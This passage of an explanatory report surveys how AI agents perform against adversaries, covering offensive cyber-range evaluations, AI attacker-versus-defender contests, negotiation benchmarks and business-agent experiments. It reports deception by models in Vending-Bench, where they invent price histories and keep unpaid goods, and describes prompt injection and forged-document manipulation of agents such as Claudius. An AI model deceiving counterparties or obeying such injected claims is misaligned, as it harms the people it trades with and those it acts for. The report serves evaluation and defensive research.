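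The attackers that learned in the benchmark saw every reply, whereas a mass mailer may see nothing unless the attack works. Withholding replies and error messages could therefore reduce the danger even where a company can't limit the number of attempts. The 0 of 36 result supports this only weakly, because those attackers couldn't see their own earlier attempts either.

An attacker can get around this by practising elsewhere. Anyone who subscribes to the same product can test attacks on their own account, see all the replies, and then use the best attack on a stranger. Rate limits and bans help at this stage because the practice runs through the company's servers. The 67% success rate on replay suggests that a practised attack often works again on the same model, but the replays repeated whole sequences of inputs in the same scenario, and a real target's setup would differ. If the agent runs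 on a model with downloadable weights, the attacker can practise in private without limit, as the attackers of KataGo did.

Because budgets differ so much, a result is more useful when it covers several of them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which tests recent Gemini models and others, defines resistance as the share of scenarios that withstand the first k adaptive attempts. It sets one cutoff at 150 attempts and caps the search at 320. A bank that expects to block an attacker after ten attempts could use the figure for k = 10, provided the attacker hasn't already practised on a copy of the agent.

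## Do AI hacking scores hold up against defended networks?

When an AI system attacks a computer network, its main risk is that the network's defenders will notice. Most published hacking scores come from tests in which nobody was watching for an attack.

### The price of an alarm

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player exploits a flaw in a program or website to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AI agents have become very good at them. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research institute RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a set of puzzles they had earlier given to people. The human participants had eight hours and a 2025 chatbot, and almost never solved the harder puzzles. Claude Code solved them all, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

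A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems practise attacks. Unlike a puzzle, which tests one skill at a time, a range requires an attacker to chain many steps together to take over the network. Most ranges lack an *active defender*, a person or system that watches a network during an attack and responds to it. On an undefended range, a clumsy step only wastes the intruder's time, but an active defender can notice it and undo everything the intruder has gained so far.

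A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attack takes n steps, and each step carries a chance d that the defender notices and throws the attacker out. Then

P(success) = s × (1 − d)^n

where s is the success rate on the same network with nobody watching. If an attack takes 32 steps and d is 2%, about 52% of the attacks that would have succeeded still do. If d is 5%, only 19% do.

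Some steps in a real attack are easier to detect than others, and one alarm can expose everything the intruder did before it. But an attacker that knows someone is watching can choose steps that are harder to detect. Doing so brings no advantage on an undefended range, so a model's behaviour there is a poor guide to how stealthy it could be.

Persistence is also less risky without a defender. Models tend to get further on cyber ranges when they can generate more text, because they can try more things. On a watched network, each extra attempt leaves more traces for defenders to find.

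### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has run the best-known series of range tests. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from initial exploration to full control of the network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still getting further with more computation when it reached the test's limit.

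The institute's ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software, and its tests didn't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Each version had only ten attempts, so the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems that the earlier one had failed.

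The AI Security Institute had planted a weak route for models to find in both ranges, but not in its next range, Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved that range in every completed run.

| Model | Range | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
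| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still very high for a range that its builders expected to last much longer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

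### What defended Zero Energy?

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers followed many standard defensive practices, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

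The range therefore tested whether the models could get past obstacles, which The Last Ones hardly did, but not whether they could avoid detection or keep their access while someone tried to remove them. A security team would have had 15.4 hours to notice the median run, or less if nobody was on duty overnight.

A configuration error also gave the models a head start by letting them reach more of the internal systems than the institute had planned, although they still had no login details. In effect, they began as intruders who already had a foothold. The result is therefore evidence about what these models can do inside a network, but little evidence about whether they could have got in from outside, which would have given the defences another chance to stop them.

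This error doesn't account for the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, apparently with the same head start. The comparison with The Last Ones still holds, because the institute also assumed an attacker who had already gained access when it drew its conclusion about Mythos Preview. The institute plans to separate the two stages in the next version of the range by starting some runs outside the network and others inside it.

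It is less clear whether other differences from a real company made the attack easier or harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would get less help. The institute regards the result as a minimum, since a model that passes a test may be capable of more than the test required.

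### The part of an attack that no defender sees

Attackers do some of their work without facing an opponent. An attacker looking for a flaw in a widely used program can study a private copy for as long as it likes, and nobody can raise an alarm until it uses the flaw against someone. A benchmark score for this kind of work should carry over to real attacks better than a range score does.

AI systems improved quickly on cyber benchmarks in 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review, combined about fifteen of these benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. Only one focuses on defence, and in it the model writes rules for detecting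 attacks, with no live attacker to test them.

Epoch AI was less sure about the ability to find flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage, so the companies were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

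The code library curl is an exception. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. Bugs are passive, but maintainers can remove them before an attacker arrives. If both sides have good AI tools, easy targets can become rarer even as the attacker's benchmark score rises.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that specialises in security tests of AI models, tested the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "elite" category. It also solved 20 of 22 shorter tasks at least once. Some of the 22 involved evasion, a skill that an undefended range doesn't test. But a task counted as solved even if other attempts at it failed, and an attacker who fails many times is unlikely to stay hidden.

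Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests need active defenders, mainly because current models can already solve nearly all the puzzles and will probably soon be able to beat ranges full of passive, vulnerable machines. These tests will then no longer separate strong attackers from stronger ones. The researchers also argue that attack-only tests don't measure what AI contributes to the defence. They acknowledge that tests with active defenders are much more expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. Ratings of game-playing programs also depend on the opponents, and a result against one may be a poor guide to results against another.

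### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran such contests with AI on both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The researchers told it to imitate one of five known government-linked hacking groups, because they mainly wanted to know whether AI attackers would make it harder to identify who was behind an attack. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a specialised model from Alias Robotics, the company where most of the researchers work.

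The defender had a 30-minute head start, during which it could change passwords and tighten settings. After that, it watched the alerts from its security software and could block addresses, lock accounts or shut off services when it saw an intruder. Each contest lasted about six hours, which left the attacker about five and a half.

There were 20 contests, one for each combination of hacking group, defender and network. The attacker counted as successful if it gained control of the network's central accounts or spread to at least three machines.

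| Range | Time an attacker needed with no defender | Result against Opus 4.6 | Result against alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | About 4 hours | Attacker won all 5 | Attacker won all 5 |
| Military network | About 48 hours | Attacker won none of 5 | Attacker won none of 5 |

The network determined the outcome of every contest, whichever defender or hacking group took part. On the military network, in the bottom row, the attackers may have failed for lack of time rather than because of the defenders. The times in the second column, which come from the researchers' earlier work on ranges of these two kinds, suggest that an attacker needs about 48 hours when nobody resists, so it was unlikely to succeed in five and a half, with or without a defender. Balassone and colleagues say longer sessions would have made no difference, because the attackers had no new approaches left to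 try and were repeating the same scans. They may be right, but without matching runs in which nobody defended the military network, we can't tell how much the defenders contributed.

The company network is more informative because the defenders there had a fair chance to change the result and didn't. In eight of the ten contests, the attacker took over the defender's own security software and used it to control other machines. Its instructions about the hacking groups hadn't suggested this. Adding a defender had given the attacker another tool, much as Blacklight's rejections gave useful information to people attacking image classifiers.

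A range with a defender isn't necessarily harder than one without. Opus 4.6 beat an active defender here in all ten attempts, but it never finished The Last Ones, which has no active defender. The goals were different, since The Last Ones requires all 32 steps. Difficulty also depends on the network's layout and the defender's skill.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers comes closer to isolating the defender's effect, because it compared defended networks with undefended ones. Balassone and colleagues report that AI defenders in that study cut attackers' success rates by between 0% and 55%. With a 55% cut, an attacker that succeeded in 60% of its attempts on undefended networks would succeed in 27% on defended ones.

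These figures describe AI defenders of early 2026, using free security tools on networks that were new to them. A human team that has run the same network for years might do far better, or might not be watching when an attack happens. Alias Robotics also sells AI security products, and another company in the industry supplied the ranges. These commercial interests aren't a reason to dismiss the results, which don't make alias2-mini look good, but it would be good for someone else to repeat the tests with an undefended control.

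### When the defence remembers

Large companies usually buy their detection software, and the leading products can now act against an intruder automatically. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) installed one of these products, Microsoft Defender XDR, on a practice network of eight machines. They attacked the network with NodeZero, an automated tool that companies use to test their own security. Between attacks, an AI defence agent studied what had happened and chose new security settings. The researchers tried two language models as the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small security model from Cisco.

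In early trials, alerts from one attack were still open when the next began, so the Microsoft product rated the machines as high-risk and intervened early. It restricted user accounts, cut machines off from the network and stopped NodeZero's actions, so several runs in a row produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush had to clear the old alerts after each experiment so that the next attack could get far enough to measure.

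That fix made sense for a study of security settings, but it removed the suspicion left over from earlier attacks, which real attackers face. The defence was strongest when it carried that suspicion over. In the prompt injection tests, defending models that remembered earlier rounds also lost less often than those that started afresh. An AI attacker that starts every run against a clean network has an advantage it might not have on a second attempt against the same company.

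In the same study, Prinos and Brush cite a test of eleven commercial security products, most of which neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks. They also cite a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of these, or roughly two to thirteen a day, came from real attacks. In the simple model above, d is the chance that a step gets the attacker thrown out. A team like this could have excellent detection software and still have a low d, because it could miss the few real alerts among the false ones.

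Prinos and Brush's own evidence is also limited, because they work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero, and the network was a deliberately vulnerable practice lab. NodeZero is a different kind of attacker from GPT-6.2 Astra, so the empty runs don't show that the Microsoft product would have stopped a model that could detect what was happening and change its approach.

### What real attackers did in 2026

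Until the autumn, strong benchmark results were not accompanied by an obvious increase in real attacks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly used software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences, and ran it with cheap open models or with model access that resellers had obtained illegally. One such program was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

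The NCSC said these attacks were faster and cheaper than attacks by people without the tools, and that the tools searched more thoroughly and learned immediately from their failures. But the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agency added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The attacks were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. This fits the idea that AI systems learn little about stealth from tests that never penalize noise, although the attackers may not have needed to be quiet. The agency warned that future tools might do more to avoid detection.

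The NCSC can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, and people notice noisy attacks more often than quiet ones. A careful attacker with a better model might not appear in its figures. So the assessment is good evidence about the attacks that were common in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence about the most capable ones.

Defenders have AI too, but they can't use it as freely. An attacker can run an agent on someone else's network and accept the occasional disaster, while a company that runs one on its own network has to deal with any damage. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that this imbalance would probably lead to more attacks, and he considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on. Defenders also have to be careful with new detection rules. Prinos and Brush note that Microsoft recommends running each new policy for 30 days without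 blocking anything, in case it interrupts ordinary work.

### Which networks will attackers choose?

A sceptic can fairly say that undefended ranges overstate the threat. They leave out the people who might intervene, they let a model make conspicuous mistakes without consequence, and Zero Energy gave the models a foothold. In the study with both defended and undefended runs, even AI defenders could sometimes cut an attacker's success rate by more than half. On this view, twelve wins out of twelve don't justify a forecast that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into a well-run bank.

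Many networks are not as well defended as a well-run bank's. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Richard Horne, who runs the agency, said in November that the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long and that attackers could now find on an enormous scale. The finding that good practice would stop nearly all the attacks also means that most of the victims didn't have it. For organisations like these, an undefended range may be a fairly realistic test.

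Both arguments can be right, because they concern different networks and attackers can often choose between them. A criminal who wants money from anyone can try a thousand companies and needs only the few that nobody is monitoring, so an average over all networks would understate what this criminal can do. A spy who needs one particular company's plans has to deal with whatever defences that company has, so the lack of a security team in the test could make a very large difference.

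Low costs make this choice of targets more important. Suppose security teams stopped 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded on Zero Energy. At $168 per attempt, each success would cost about $3,400 in computation, still cheap for many kinds of crime. The attacker would also lose accounts and equipment, and would first need a foothold in each network. This calculation doesn't apply to repeated attempts on one company, because its defenders would be watching for further attacks after the first alarm.

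For ordinary crime, the evidence favours the more worrying reading, because the autumn's attackers were already getting into real networks with cheap models. For attacks on a particular, closely watched organisation, the size of the reduction is unknown. The measured range of 0% to 55% comes from tests with AI defenders and older attackers, and no result from Zero Energy can supply the missing figure.

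The NCSC's confidence in good practice may not last either. Zero Energy followed many of the practices the agency recommends, and two models still beat it in every run they finished. The attacks that good practice would have stopped came mostly from people with cheaper tools. If criminals get models as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards, more will depend on whether someone is watching the network and how quickly they act. In April the AI Security Institute said it planned to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which Zero Energy only partly provided.

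## How do AI agents fare against counterparties who want the better of them?

An intruder and a security team want opposite things, but a buyer and a seller usually both want a deal and disagree only about its terms. An AI agent negotiating for someone can miss a deal that would have helped both sides, which usually indicates poor bargaining. It can also accept terms that give the other side nearly all the benefit, which may mean that an opponent has found a weakness. Many negotiation results combine these two kinds of failure.

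### Value created and share captured

A *reservation price* is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Suppose the owner of a used bike will take anything from $60 up, and a buyer will pay at most $100. Any price in between leaves both of them better off. The *surplus*, meaning their total gain from the deal, is $40. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, define the buyer's share of it as

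(b − p) / (b − s)

where b is the buyer's reservation price, s is the seller's, and p is the price they agree on. At $70, the buyer gains $30 and the seller $10, so the buyer's share is 75%. Haggling over the price changes the shares but not the $40. If the talks fail, both sides get nothing. If the owner wanted at least $110, no price would suit both, and an agent that closed the deal anyway would lose money for somebody.

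When a deal has several terms, a negotiator can also increase the surplus. For example, a buyer may badly want a bike delivered this week while the seller doesn't care when it leaves. Early delivery then adds to the surplus, and the seller can ask for something in return.

The share of talks that end in agreement is a poor measure of how well an agent fares against an opponent. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares, and a simulation works out how the agreements affect their economies. A language model that reasoned step by step reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 on the benchmark's index of economic health. An agent that also revised its strategy after seeing how earlier deals had turned out scored 68.8.

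### Losing value without an exploiter

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine language models with a game-theoretic ideal. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, but the seller didn't. Each round of delay shrank each side's profit by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, a $40 profit is worth $36 in the second round and $32.40 in the third.

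The models took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the ideal equilibrium, where each side draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. They closed 98.9% of their deals and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before subtracting losses from delay. After subtracting those losses, they kept 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in the ideal equilibrium.

In these negotiations each model bargained with a copy of itself, and the two copies lost value together by talking for too long. That gap of 30 percentage points therefore does not measure the damage an opponent can do. It also depends on the discount factors, which ranged from 0.9 down to a severe 0.4. When both sides had a factor of 0.9, the models kept 74.7% of the value, against an ideal of 97.5%. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test because a round between two AI agents takes seconds and may cost a real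 company almost nothing.

Delay also erased the more capable models' advantage. Before discounting for delay, the companies' flagship models captured 98.9% of the surplus and their weakest models 91.0%. But the flagships haggled longer, and both groups kept about 65% after discounting.

The weakest models also signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagship models never did. These losses, too, occurred without a skilled opponent. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check before an agent signs anything, which would catch such mistakes against any counterparty.

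In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) had AI agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had private priorities, but in some negotiations the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations under each condition with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

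The agents understood the lists. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's priorities in their private reasoning was correct. But they didn't get better terms. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal outcome, sellers averaged 0.446 when neither side had a list and 0.402 when only the seller had one. Their buyers' average rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The sellers' drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the gain an informed seller should have made.

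Sellers mostly used the list to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer conceded instead. The share of talks that failed also rose from 13% to 22%. The average scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, giving the seller the list reduced the two sides' combined score from about 0.95 to 0.87.

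Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents state, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. The deals were no closer to efficient, and among fully informed pairs the failure rate was 20% with these statements and 13% without. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the agents didn't connect one to the next.

The best predictor of the final price was the first price that either side named. How much the agents cared about price hardly mattered. This is only a correlation, but an earlier experiment suggests that the opening offer partly caused the result. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), three old Gemini models acting as buyers paid between $5 and $15 more on average for a camera when the seller's opening price was raised from $520 to $550 and nothing else was changed.

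The Salesforce experiment therefore shows weak bargaining and a habit that an opponent could exploit by opening high, although nobody in the experiment was trying to exploit it.

### What a stronger opponent changes

Bergemann and colleagues came closer to testing this. They had five models from 2025 buy and sell in 15,000 negotiations, against each other and against copies of themselves. Every pairing used the same 600 listings, so differences in a model's results between pairings reflect the opponent.

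As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. It then made concessions until the buyer agreed. It captured 77.0% of the surplus on average and still closed 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides. Sellers had an advantage because they always named the first price. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, averaged 24.3% of the surplus against all sellers but only 11.6% against o3. Although it conceded faster than any other buyer, it closed the fewest deals.

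In 200 of the 600 listings, no price could satisfy both sides, so the right result was no deal. As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted less than its own minimum in 11.5% of these cases when the buyer was o3. Its average over all five buyers was 2.3%, so it never made this mistake against the other four. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistake in 9.5% of cases against o3 and in none against the rest. Every agent had instructions to check its limit before accepting an offer.

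The opponent caused these failures. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 against only the other four buyers would have seen no violations in 800 of these impossible negotiations, and could easily have concluded that the model always respects its limit.

The figures probably understate what a determined opponent could do. o3 started each negotiation afresh and had no special training against GPT-4.1. Bergemann and colleagues did train two small Qwen models against a fixed copy of GPT-4.1, as the Go researchers trained their adversary against KataGo, but with the aim of producing better negotiators rather than an attack. The models first learned to imitate another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led them to reach fewer deals. Training against GPT-4.1 then increased the number of deals but reversed part of the gain in surplus. The reward did not properly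 penalise bad agreements, so the result doesn't show how much a dedicated exploiter could have taken.

However, a low share isn't always the opponent's doing. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller. But Qwen sellers averaged about 30% against copies of themselves, so this looks more like a general tendency to sell at low prices. Qwen3-Max's deals captured 98.7% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay, so a test that scored only the total would have rated it highly and missed how little it kept as a seller.

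### Real goods, friendly colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents by having them trade people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a $100 budget. Their agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system with no human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

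In that market, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. The company also ran three simulated versions, and in two of them each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Both differences are substantial given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

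The people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

But nobody in Project Deal was trying to defraud anyone. The participants were colleagues, one of whom asked for a gentle approach so that people would think of him as nice. Anthropic writes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Some people did tell their agents to bargain hard, but after Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, this had no significant effect. (Instructions can matter more when they are more specific. In the supply-chain experiment, the discount factors that the agents were told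 to use affected the split more than anything else the researchers varied.)

The price gap therefore shows a difference in ordinary bargaining skill, and the gap would probably be larger if the stronger side wanted to take advantage. The survey result is more worrying for hostile markets. If people can't tell that their agent is getting worse prices, they won't complain when counterparties find a weakness in it, and its developer may not hear about the problem for a long time.

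### Shopping among honest and dishonest sellers

In Project Deal, agents could look for another buyer or seller if they didn't like an offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) studied this kind of choice in a market simulated at Microsoft. Shopping agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, while agents for the businesses answered their questions and sent proposals. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase had value only if it included everything the customer had asked for.

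When the search tool always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gains for customers. Customers gained less with a realistic search tool, and increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced their gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. None of the businesses lied in these tests, so the losses came from the agents' own poor choices.

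The agents also strongly preferred whichever proposal arrived first, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was smaller in some cases. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business could exploit this preference without lying, by replying faster than its competitors.

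The researchers then let some businesses lie in their descriptions. They tried invented awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection. The stronger injection was written as an emergency warning that rival restaurants were under investigation.

| Shopping agent | Invented awards, reviews and scare stories | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
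| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version, for restaurants |
| GPT-4o | More money went to the liars | Often sent them every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More money went to the liars, especially with invented awards and reviews | Often sent them every payment |

This comparison isolates the harm caused by an opponent, because a control version of the same market had honest descriptions. It also shows how a weak agent can look safe. Qwen3-14B sent the liars little money, mainly because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

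The lies were fixed texts, though, and Bansal and colleagues note that no participant in their markets learned from earlier results. So Sonnet 4.5's excellent score doesn't measure how it would do against a seller who rewrites the description after every lost sale. In some tests, the model also accepted the first proposal every time, so it could resist lies and still be easy to exploit.

### The shop that gave away a PlayStation

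People who keep trying new tricks are a harder test. Willison's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, connected Claude Sonnet 3.7 to a small vending machine in Anthropic's office and told it to make a profit. The model lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

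Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had better tools, had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and reported to an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic concluded that Claudius had become much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but that the more adversarial employees could still take advantage of it.

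During a vote on what to call the new chief executive, for example, one employee claimed that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual chief executive. Seymour Cash was a weak safeguard. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and Anthropic notes that it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

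The improved profits may also overstate how much harder Claudius had become to cheat. Anthropic says it helped that employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. It's impossible to tell from the accounts alone how much of the improvement came from Claudius resisting customers better and how much came from fewer of them trying.

Anthropic then handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and had to stop charging for goods. According to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), Claudius cut every price to zero. After Seymour Cash restored order, another reporter produced a PDF about the company's legal status and minutes of a board meeting that never took place. The journalists convinced Claudius that they were its board and that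 Cash had to step down.

Stern's *In an experiment, Claude ran a vending machine in the WSJ newsroom* recounts that Claudius also gave away a PlayStation, ordered a live fish and lost more than $1,000. Futurism's *King Claudius* reports that the team in charge ended the experiment after three weeks.

This is strong evidence that opponents can ruin a business agent that copes with ordinary customers. The reporters also adapted in a way a fixed test can't, coming back with better forgeries when order returned. But this was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment. The newsroom tried the setups from both phases, the reporters were there to find faults, and Anthropic had added no special defences. Nobody ran the same machine among honest customers in the same newsroom, so the $1,000 loss can't provide a general estimate of how much worse agents do against opponents.

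### Alone and against rivals

Andon Labs also runs simulated vending businesses, which are easier to compare. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company reports results for the three models on both tests. Each model started with $500 and played six times alone, then all three competed in four Arena games.

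| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The last column can't be read as the effect of opponents alone, because the three machines share the same customers and each would probably earn less even if its rivals never changed a price. Separating the two effects would require a third test in which the rival machines follow a fixed routine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the solo test includes adversarial suppliers, so that test isn't fully passive either. GPT-6 Sol came first on both tests, so the solo ranking did identify the Arena winner. The gap between the other two in the Arena is too small to mean much after four games.

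The models took advantage of others as well. All three deceived suppliers, according to Andon Labs. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

One model exploited another more clearly in an earlier Arena game. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks for less than $2.15. As soon as they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the new price, and Sol complained to the simulated management. The trick worked because Opus 5 trusted the agreement, but such a trick stops working once the rival changes its price, which it can do the next day. Claudius's reporters faced no such limit, because each new story could get them something else for free.

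Making agents more suspicious can also hurt their performance. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on the solo test in November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test, remembered details from a paper about it, and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

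Some of the agent's suspicion was justified because, according to the test's description, suppliers may cheat or go out of business. The agent's low rank may also have other causes. But a shop has to buy from someone, and an agent that treats every supplier as a possible fraud gives up some of the gains it could have shared with honest ones.

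## Why do fraud detectors lose accuracy once fraudsters respond to them?

A bank that is too suspicious loses good customers, so it wants to stop only the payments that are probably fraudulent. It usually relies on a detector, a program that has learned from past cases. Each case is a list of features, such as the amount and the age of the account, labeled "fraud" or "honest". Developers train the detector on some of the cases and score it on the rest. *Recall* is the share of fraud that the detector catches, and *precision* is the share of flagged payments that are fraud. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

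A test on old fraud cases is passive because the thieves in those cases were trying to evade the detector the bank had at the time. If that detector looked for foreign recipients and ignored the amount, thieves would have sent large sums to domestic accounts, and a new detector that flags large sums would score very well on their cases. That score would accurately measure how well the new detector works against people who don't know about it. The labels also depend on older detectors, because banks record unnoticed fraud as honest payments.

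### Spammers and their filters

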